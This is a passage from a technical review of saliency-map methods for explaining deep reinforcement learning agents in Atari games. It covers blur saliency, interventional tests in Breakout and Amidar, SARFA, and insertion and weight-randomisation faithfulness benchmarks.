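The totals also don't show how many students changed their minds, which matters with so few people. If seven switched from the overfit agent to the control agent and nobody switched back, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If ten switched to the control agent and three switched away from it, the totals would be the same, but a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. The comments about green dots are better evidence that the maps had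 an effect, because they give the reason for the change.

### Three agents that played badly

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to look for faults in agents that never reached human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maps of several partly trained agents were bright along the corridors and dark over the ghosts and the player's character. Eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, so Greydanus and colleagues suggest that these agents used the corridors to work out where they were. Because the ghosts were dark on the maps, the researchers checked the rewards and found that being caught gave a reward of zero.

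A map can be useful without proving anything. Watching the agent play is enough to see that it runs into ghosts, but the map suggested a specific reason why. That explanation still needs to be tested, because being caught can cut the game short and so reduce the return, which gives the agent some reason to avoid ghosts. Retraining the agent with a penalty for being caught would show whether the missing penalty was the problem. If it was, the agent should start to avoid ghosts, and the ghosts should become brighter on the map.

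In Frostbite, the player leaps between floating platforms. The map was bright at the goal at the top of the screen and dark over the platform where the agent was about to land. Greydanus and colleagues thought the goal was distracting the agent from the next jump.

In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars without hitting them. In the frame that Greydanus and colleagues show, the actor's map is bright over the distant mountains and dark over a blue car that the agent should be tracking. They presume that the agent used the mountains as an anchor for navigation.

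This is plausible, because a fixed feature on the horizon could help an agent judge its direction. One could test this by shifting the mountains sideways, leaving the road unchanged, and seeing whether the agent steers differently. The dark car has other possible explanations. The agent receives greyscale frames, in which a blue car may contrast only weakly with the road, while mountains against the sky may have a sharp edge. Blur saliency would then favour the mountains even if the network were equally sensitive to both. The car may also have been visible for several frames already, so the memory layer could hold its position.

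The Jacobian maps that Wang and colleagues made for Enduro in 2015 looked quite different. Their advantage map was bright when a car was directly ahead. The two studies used different agents and different kinds of map, and the evidence from each is only one or two frames, so we can't conclude that agents that drive well watch the car and agents that drive badly watch the scenery.

### Why the ball in Pong was dark

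The memory layer could also explain why the ball is dark on the Pong maps. If the LSTM has already stored the ball's position and speed, the agent could be following the ball closely while the map shows almost nothing there. Greydanus names memory as a major limitation of the method.

The preliminary memory test fits this explanation. Shrinking the LSTM's stored values had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle, when the ball was also dark on the map. But the test shrinks everything in memory at once, so it can't show that the effect comes from losing the ball's path. The memory could also hold the agent's place in a memorised series of actions.

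Memorised play is possible in Pong. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied another recurrent Pong agent that won with a kill shot. They converted its network into a finite-state machine, in which each state specifies an action and the current frame determines the next state. Wherever different frames led to different states, they tried removing the branches one by one and kept each removal that did not lower the score. In Pong, they could remove every branch. The resulting machine played the same fixed list of actions whatever was on the screen and still scored the maximum of 21.

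Before this pruning, the branch the machine took depended on a tiny difference in where the ball started in odd and even rounds. A gradient-based map of that decision highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, although the decision did not affect the score. A map that highlights the ball can therefore be as misleading as one that leaves it dark.

However, Danesh and colleagues used a version of the game without randomness, an advantage the 2018 agent probably did not have. According to Gymnasium's *Atari*, the documentation of a standard software package for these games, versions v0 and v4 repeat each action for 2, 3 or 4 frames, chosen at random. Version v0 also has a 25 percent chance of replacing an action with the previous one. The notebook from Greydanus and colleagues runs Breakout in v0, and Greydanus's training code lists Pong in v4.

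If the Pong agent played in either version, a memorised list of actions would soon go wrong, because after 50 actions the game would typically be about 6 frames ahead of or behind schedule. Memory of the ball's path would be much less affected, because each new frame corrects it and a prediction one step ahead would be wrong by at most one frame of movement. This counts against the claim of full determinism and supports the memory explanation.

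Koul and colleagues extracted a machine with only three states from a recurrent Pong agent, and in that machine the current frame alone determined the action. This would be stronger evidence against memory if they had not also removed the randomness from the game. Without randomness, the same frames recur in the same order, so a rule that links each frame to an action produces the same play as a memorised list. Neither result shows how an agent copes when the timing varies.

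A third explanation involves the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down to follow the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the heights of the paddle and the ball are more than 99 percent correlated. When they made this paddle invisible, agents trained on normal Pong fell to the level of random play, even though their importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent that can read the ball's height from either object may hardly react when only one is blurred, so both would appear dark, as in the 2018 map.

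The fall in score does not prove that the agents had relied on the paddle for this purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) cautions that scores can also drop because an agent adapts poorly to a changed game.

Blurring the latest frame can't separate these three explanations, since they all predict a dark ball. An experiment that erases objects from the last 20 frames or so, and recomputes the memory from the altered frames, could. The explanations predict different changes in the actor's output:

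| Explanation | Ball erased from latest frame | Ball erased from last 20 frames | Ball and opponent erased from last 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised actions | Small | Small | Small |
| Memory holds the ball's path | Small | Large | Large |
| Opponent's paddle replaces the ball | Small | Small | Large |

Erasing objects creates unusual frames, which could partly explain a large change. A second experiment would avoid this by changing the game. Delfosse and colleagues used a version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. In that version, one could shift the ball a few pixels up or down in mid-flight and see where the agent moves its paddle. If the agent follows the ball, the paddle should go to where the ball will now arrive, but if it has memorised a series of actions, the paddle should go to where the ball would have arrived without the shift.

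## Testing the readings by changing the game

Moving the Pong ball in mid-flight would change the game itself, not just the picture the network receives. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen used this kind of intervention to test three readings of saliency maps, one in Breakout and two in the maze game Amidar. They concluded that their results supported none of them.

### What researchers had claimed from the maps

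They began with 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of map: Jacobian maps, perturbation-based maps, object maps (which mask one whole object at a time) and maps from attention modules. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

For all 46 claims, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. For 40 of them (87 percent), they also inferred from the map and the agent's play that the policy must have learned a particular feature. They ran further experiments for only 3 claims (7 percent).

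Those three experiments all supported the claims. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left although this no longer cleared the aliens. Rupprecht and colleagues had inferred that a Seaquest agent had not learned when to surface for air. When they then watched it play, it mostly died of suffocation.

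More than half of the 46 claims come from two papers, neither of which tested its claims with an experiment. A 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues made 17 of them, and the first version of the paper by Greydanus and colleagues made 8. Leaving out the paper by Yang and colleagues only raises the share of tested claims from 7 to 10 percent.

Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims are unfalsifiable. Their example is the claim that the Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy. They argue that it is unclear what would show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver. This objection goes a little too far, because one could test the claim by swapping the diver for an enemy and comparing how often the agent shoots.

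### Changing the state instead of the pixels

A game keeps a state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. A fixed function $F$ draws that state as pixels, and the network turns the pixels into logits, which determine the action:

$$\text{game state}\;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\;\text{pixels}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{logits}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{action}$$

Blurring or masking changes the pixels after $F$ has drawn them, so training did not determine how the network should respond to the altered frame. If the experimenter changes the state instead, $F$ draws an ordinary frame.

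Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

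The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causality and describes an intervention that changes more than the thing one wants to study. Whether an intervention is semantics-preserving or fat-hand depends on the concept being tested. For example, mirroring a Breakout board preserves "there is a tunnel in the wall" but not "there is a tunnel on the left", so the same change can be a fair test of one claim but not another.

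They also propose a template for stating claims that an experiment could refute: *X is salient, so the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B*. X is a set of things on the screen, and R is what the network represents about them. The network's weights do not change after training, so if R makes X bright, X should stay bright under any change to the game that preserves the concept. To measure this, they average the saliency scores in a box around each object.

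Such a test checks only part of the claim. It can show that the bright patch does not come from R, but we have to watch the agent play to find out whether it does B.

Editing the state is difficult in the usual Atari software, which runs the original game programs and hides the state in the console's memory. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) therefore provides new versions of Atari games that an experimenter can stop at any frame, export the state from, edit and resume. The games look nearly identical to the originals but are not exact copies, because the original source code is not public. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) compared agents trained on both versions and found similar scores in Breakout and Amidar.

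For each of their two games, Atrey and colleagues trained an agent for 40 million steps with A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm that Greydanus and colleagues used. The networks were feed-forward, with no LSTM to store information from earlier frames.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In one Breakout frame, the blur map was bright over a gap in the wall of bricks. This suggests that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and positions the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright patch.

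Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks left to right, and then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The area around the tunnel did not light up as before in either case. They also slid the bricks sideways by different distances. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained this. But when they moved the ball and paddle to the far left, the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency depended on location and not simply on the tunnel.

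The agent may have learned to dig a tunnel in only one place. Foley and colleagues found this behaviour in two Breakout agents trained with PPO, another actor-critic algorithm. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion. They let the agent play 30 times and counted the steps until it hit the last brick. An agent that looks for tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it is, but the median ranged from 17 to 400 steps. One agent kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen and the other to the centre column, whatever the board looked like.

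If the A2C agent had a similar habit, the original map may have been accurate. It would have highlighted the place where this agent digs, and the mistake would be to conclude that the agent responds the same way to tunnels anywhere. The network allows such a habit. Its convolutional layers respond to a pattern wherever it appears, but the next layer has separate weights for each position, and an agent that always digs in one place gets little practice elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues measured only the saliency, but one could check this explanation by letting the game continue from each altered frame and recording where the ball hits the wall.

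The reading they tested was also broader than the original. Greydanus and colleagues described a "tunneling mode" tied to one location and did not say that the agent could recognise a tunnel anywhere.

Another possibility is that the mirrored wall was unfamiliar. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents on an editable copy of Amidar, where the player scores by walking along the lines of a grid. When they marked one of the 88 line segments as already walked, an agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its previous level, even though less of the grid remained to be walked. An edited state can therefore make sense to a person and still cause the agent to play badly. Some edited states are open to the same objection as blurred frames, that training never determined the network's response to them.

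### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent could have linked each score to the next move on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its path.

They altered the displayed score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 steps with those of a normal game, averaging over 50 runs. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in the score's saliency, both measured against the normal game.

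| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Set to 3,000, then lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the score stayed about as salient as in a normal game. Even the highest correlation, 0.274, accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since the agent played quite differently even when the maps were very similar.

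They write that the correlations for object maps were insignificant for all but one of the changes, but their appendix shows the reverse. Only the fixed score has an insignificant p-value (0.20), and the other three p-values are below 0.001. Part of the correlation may also come from how they handled deaths. When an agent died early, they kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, so both measures moved away from their normal-game values together.

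The weak correlations suggest that the score's brightness on the map is a poor predictor of how well the agent will play. They do not show that the map was wrong to highlight the score, because the effect of blurring the digits can stay the same when the digits change. Altering the score changed the agent's play, as one would expect if those pixels affect its actions.

The results give less support to the idea that the agent memorised a route. A fixed score contains no information about progress, so it should badly disrupt an agent that uses the score to look up its next move. But Atrey and colleagues single out the two changes that made the score jump around as the ones that degraded performance. The agent may have been sensitive to sudden changes in the digits without using the score to find its way.

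### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third reading began with the impression that enemies were brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. This would suggest that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them.

Atrey and colleagues recorded each of the five enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of one episode. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. Their results for object maps are below. A negative correlation means an enemy was brighter when it was closer.

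| Enemy | Correlation, normal play | Correlation, enemies moved | p-value, normal play | p-value, enemies moved | Slope, normal play | Slope, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | 0.26 | 0.97 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | 0.35 | 0.68 | −0.001 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | 0.00016 | 0.79 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.75 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
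| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.001 | −0.033 |

They conclude that distance and saliency are unrelated, both in normal play and when they move the enemies. The table supports this better for the moved enemies than for normal play, where two of the correlations are close to −0.3. The one for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. It is listed as −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35, but over 1,000 frames a correlation that large would have a far smaller p-value, whereas −0.030 would give almost exactly 0.35. The correlation for enemy 4 does match its p-value, so that enemy was brighter when it was close. Enemy 3 shows a weaker relationship in the opposite direction.

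With blur maps, the impression was right for all five enemies. The observed correlations range from −0.19 to −0.32, and every p-value is below 10⁻⁸. Consecutive frames are similar, so these p-values overstate the certainty, but all the correlations are negative.

Moving the enemies mostly removed the relationship. For enemies 2 to 5, the correlations on the blur maps were between −0.01 and 0.13, and none was significant. These samples were smaller (the reported correlations and p-values imply only about 110 measurements for enemy 2, for example), but 110 is still enough to make a correlation as strong as the one in normal play unlikely. Enemy 1 was salient most often and so had the largest sample. Its correlation was −0.126 (p = 0.01), compared with −0.204 in normal play, so distance may still have some effect.

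Enemies near the player tended to be brighter on the blur maps, but in most cases their nearness was probably not the cause. Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy's distance from the player is tied to its position on the board and how far the game has progressed, and either could affect its brightness.

The Jacobian results after moving the enemies are uninformative. The appendix lists a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly 0 for every enemy, although a correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1. The calculation probably failed, or the saliency did not vary.

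Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour directly by replacing the enemies' timetable with other movement rules, including one that made enemies chase the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player and disabled the jump that lets the player escape. Their A2C agent then died quickly under every rule except the timetable it had trained with. They concluded that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

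The comparison is somewhat uneven, because enemies that follow the timetable jump back to their scheduled positions and so never surround the player. Still, the quick deaths under the other rules are better evidence than any change in a saliency map that the agent has not learned to avoid enemies.

### How far the verdict reaches

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* concludes that a saliency map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent but cannot confirm one by itself. The survey strongly supports this as a rule of practice, because researchers had tested so few of their claims. The case studies also support it, but their evidence is narrower.

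Atrey and colleagues chose the three readings by watching episodes and noting behaviour that was unusual, interesting or often discussed. These readings were not a random sample of the 46 published claims, so we cannot estimate what share of those claims is wrong from the fact that all three failed. Each result also comes from a single agent, and agents trained on the same game can learn different habits, as the two PPO agents did.

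The agents that Atrey and colleagues tested had no memory layer, unlike those that Greydanus and colleagues studied. Atrey and colleagues expect that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, which do have one. If an experimenter moves the bricks between frames, for example, the agent's memory still holds the old wall, so its response depends on both the old wall and the new one.

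The case studies also don't establish whether the maps correctly show how sensitive the output is to each region of a given frame. A map could do this perfectly and still fail all three tests, because the tests concern what the agent has learned about tunnels, scores and enemies in general. Checking the maps themselves requires other methods, such as randomising the network's weights and seeing whether the map changes.

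### Later tests of the same kind

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept the criticism and try to make maps more testable. They compute saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs while keeping the total the same. They add up the saliency on each object over 50 frames to get its share of the total saliency, then check whether that share predicts what happens when they change the object.

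In Breakout they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. The bricks received about 60 percent of the total in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20 percent in A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

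A value of −1 means the agent lost all its reward. The DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent, although it altered a similar number of pixels.

This is good evidence that the maps carried information about the agents, because the bricks' share matched which agents would fail. Three other saliency methods, one of them perturbation-based, also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. But the four algorithms form only two groups, which differ in more than their maps. For example, DQN and QR-DQN learn from stored past experience, which could make them fragile for other reasons. A stronger test would be to compare agents trained with the same algorithm and see whether those with a higher share on the bricks lose more reward.

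Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls. In 100 trials per agent, the agent could reach either ball but not both, and usually went for the one with the larger share of saliency. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Even when the second ball earned no reward, it kept some saliency and the agents still sometimes played it.

Other researchers have focused on behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* introduces HackAtari, which changes the original Atari games by editing their memory, so no copies are needed. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and many of the variations are easier than the original. In one variation of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still. People who had practised the original games did better on the variations in 13 of 15 games. The agents mostly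 did worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

The comparison with people shows that the variations are not simply harder, but it doesn't show which shortcut an agent relied on, or even that it relied on one. An unfamiliar screen may disturb a network in ways that wouldn't affect a person. Identifying the shortcut takes a more specific change, such as hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong.

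*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies similar tests to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One test adds noise to parts of the image that should not matter and checks whether the map and the action stay the same. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between maps before and after the noise was 0.995 for the proposed method, ISS, and 0.959 for attention maps. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a map that never changed would score 1. A second test, closer to the Amidar score experiment, changes the texture or shape of irrelevant regions, or adds patches, and measures whether the map changes more when the action changes more.

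None of these tests has a known right answer to compare a map with. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes a differentiable version of the Atari console as a test case for explanation methods, because the console's workings are complex but fully known.

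## Measuring which maps are faithful on Atari

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* provides known answers about how the console turns joystick movements into pixels, but not about how a trained agent chooses actions from those pixels. Researchers therefore test agents' saliency maps in two ways that don't require a known answer. In the first, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes. In the second, they hide or reveal pixels in the order the map ranks them and check how fast the output changes. Huber and colleagues ran both tests on five perturbation-based methods, including blur saliency, and no method did well on every version of the second test.

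### Two numerical tests

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and making a new map after each step. It also compared maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from normally trained networks. If a map stays the same in both tests, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

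Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

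Passing the randomization check is weak evidence that a saliency method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. The check can therefore identify a bad method, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

The second test, input degradation, has two forms. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first, and the output should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Insertion starts from a fully altered image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. In the original versions for classifiers, deletion sets pixels to zero and insertion starts from a blurred image, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The insertion score is the area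 under the curve of outputs. If $x_0$ is the fully altered image, $x_m$ is the complete one and $f$ is the output, then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{f(x_{k-1})+f(x_k)}{2}$$

### Good states and good actions

Computing a saliency map for an agent requires choosing which output $f$ to explain. Huber and colleagues studied DQN agents, whose outputs are $Q$ values. Each $Q$ value is the sum of the state's value and the action's advantage, so it depends on both how good the state is and how good the action is. Suppose three actions have $Q$ values of 20.2, 20.0 and 19.8, and hiding the score display lowers all three by 2. The display gets a high score on a saliency map of $Q$, although hiding it doesn't change which action is best.

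Huber and colleagues therefore ran the insertion test on two outputs. One was the $Q$ value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects the state. The other was an estimate of the advantage, which is the chosen action's $Q$ value minus the average over all actions. In the example, hiding the display lowers the $Q$ value by about 10 percent and leaves the advantage estimate at 0.2.

SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), the alternative score by Puri and colleagues, builds this distinction into the map with two requirements. Specificity means that a region should score high only if hiding it lowers the value of the chosen action more than the values of the others. Relevance means that a region should score low if hiding it mainly changes the values of the other actions. In one chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect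 the value of the move the program chose, so the pawn should score low.

Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state with a region hidden. For specificity, SARFA turns the $Q$ values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

For relevance, it leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares $P_{\text{rem}}$ of the remaining actions, and measures how much these change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

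$$D=\sum_{a\ne\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)},\qquad K=\frac1{1+D}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

In this made-up example, the original $Q$ values are 2, 1 and 0, so the agent chooses the first action. The blur score is half the sum of the squared changes.

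| Effect of hiding the region | New $Q$ values | Blur score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every action falls by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: only the chosen action falls, by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| C: only the third action rises, by 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Blur saliency ranks region A above region B, although A has no bearing on the agent's choice. SARFA ranks B above A. Region C shows how little the relevance part of SARFA's score can matter. Hiding C affects only an action that the agent did not choose, yet C scores almost as high as B. For relevance alone to halve B's score, the divergence would have to be about 5, roughly 11 times the divergence for C.

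SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every $Q$ value by 10 doesn't change what a greedy agent does, but it raises B's score from 0.39 to 0.67. If hiding a region makes the chosen action more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative and the formula no longer gives a score between 0 and 1, the range that Puri and colleagues specify.

Their main evidence comes from chess, where they hid a piece by removing it from the board. Forty club-level players solved 72 percent of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57 percent with no map and 41 percent with maps that used Greydanus and colleagues' scoring formula. The players solved only 25 percent with maps from Iyer and colleagues' method, which is based on the change in the chosen move's $Q$ value. This suggests that a poor map can be worse than none. But the experiment measures how well a map points people to the solution, and a map could do that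 without reflecting how the program found its move.

### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues trained one DQN agent each on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. They had no recurrent memory and saw the last four frames as an 84-by-84 image with four channels. The five methods were:

- Occlusion, which covers a square patch and records the change in the chosen action's $Q$ value.
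- Blur saliency, which they call Noise Sensitivity, applied to the whole set of $Q$ values instead of logits.
- RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and gives each pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when the pixel is visible.
- LIME, which divides the image into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches are present.
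- SARFA, with either blurred or black circles.

All of these methods have settings, such as patch size, that people often adjust until the map looks reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations and chose among them by insertion score on ten varied Ms. Pac-Man frames. They only allowed settings that produced a map within three seconds. For blur saliency this meant circles with a radius of 3 pixels, although a radius of 2 had a higher combined tuning score (3.08 against 0.94). The final results therefore compare the methods under this time limit rather than with their best settings.

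### Why blur saliency did badly on the weight check

For the first test, Huber and colleagues scrambled the weights in the network's five layers, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps from before and after on 1,000 frames per game. They used three similarity measures, including rank correlation. Most methods' maps depended on the weights about as strongly as those of the best gradient-based methods did in earlier studies. LIME's maps stayed similar on one measure, which responds to edges, probably because LIME uses the same patches whatever the weights are.

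Blur saliency was the clear exception. Its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, even though that layer computes the action values from the network's features. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. But the maps depended far more on the weights when they used occlusion's score, which considers only the chosen action. They see this as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection that blur saliency adds up changes over all actions.

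The algebra suggests why the original score is so insensitive. The output layer computes $q=Wh+b$, where $h$ holds the activations of the layer before it. If blurring a region changes $h$ by $\delta h$, the blur score is $\tfrac12\|W\delta h\|^2$. For random weights with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and $n$ actions, the expected score is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\|W\delta h\|^2\Big]=\tfrac n2\,s^2\,\|\delta h\|^2$$

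With a random output layer, the map therefore roughly shows how much each region changes the hidden features. The trained network's map probably looks similar, because regions that barely change the features can't score high in either map.

However, the repair both replaced a squared score with a signed one and ignored every action except the chosen one. Squared scores are never negative, so the black background always has the lowest score, and this alone makes any two maps of the same frame similar. In a signed map, the background falls in the middle, and scrambling the weights can move an object from above it to below it. Integrated gradients behaved in much the same way in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Squaring the chosen action's change would show how much of the improvement comes from the sign and how much from ignoring the other actions.

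Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a region, no weights above them can make that region affect the output. The result is still a good reason not to use blur saliency to explain a choice between actions, but it doesn't mean that the maps are unaffected by what the network learned.

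Object-level summaries of saliency differ between trained networks. Beylier and colleagues compared agents trained with their four algorithms by how saliency was divided among objects. On a scale from 0 (no separation between algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), the four games scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The differences also appeared with their three other saliency methods. Since all the agents had the same network design and were compared on the same frames, the differences must come from the learned weights.

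### What the insertion test found

For the second test, Huber and colleagues started from a fully hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the image. They hid pixels with either black, which removes most objects because Atari backgrounds are mostly black, or random brightness values. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how perturbation-based maps are made. The table shows average scores over 1,000 frames when the hidden pixels were black. It includes one of the three LIME variants, and random maps serve as a baseline.

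| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur saliency | SARFA | RISE | LIME (SLIC) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, $Q$ value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, $Q$ value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, $Q$ value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
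| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, $Q$ value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Blur saliency beat random maps in all eight rows, often narrowly, and had the lowest score of the five methods in five of them. Occlusion generally did well on the $Q$ value and SARFA on the advantage, except in Breakout, where LIME was strongest. The maps fit this pattern. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at did. The displayed score carries some information about the state's value, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

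With random brightness values, the results were much worse. Blur saliency and occlusion each beat random maps in only three of the eight comparisons, SARFA in one and RISE in six. This seems to be because the maps and the test hide pixels differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 on the black test but 0.54 on the random one. With grey patches, it scored 0.32 on the black test and 2.98 on the random one. Grey may suit the random test because random values between 0 and 1 average to mid-grey. The blur maps also did better on the random test, although blurring is meant to avoid depending on a particular colour.

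So the insertion test has the same problem that led Huber and colleagues to reject the deletion test. A map made with black patches predicts what happens when black covers the image, and a test that also uses black confirms that prediction. The result tells us how the network responds to only one kind of change.

High scores can also be misleading. Huber and colleagues divided each $Q$ value by the value for the complete frame, so a curve that stayed at the original value would score 1 on the scale the table appears to use. On that scale, a score of 3.08 means that partly hidden frames had, on average, about three times the value of the real frame. Frames with a small original value may inflate this average, but it still suggests that the agent overrates these strange images. This effect raises a map's score, even though a map doesn't need to produce it to be faithful.

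Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether the question is about the state or the action, and on what kind of change to the image is meaningful. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles is suited to finding which objects affected the choice of move, while occlusion with black patches is suited to finding which objects affected the value of the state. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from one agent per game and one learning algorithm.

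### Do gradient-based maps work for agents?

The benchmark did not include gradient-based maps. Rosynski and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation to the other gradient-based methods, and they conclude that the failure Adebayo and colleagues reported does not seem to apply to deep reinforcement learning.

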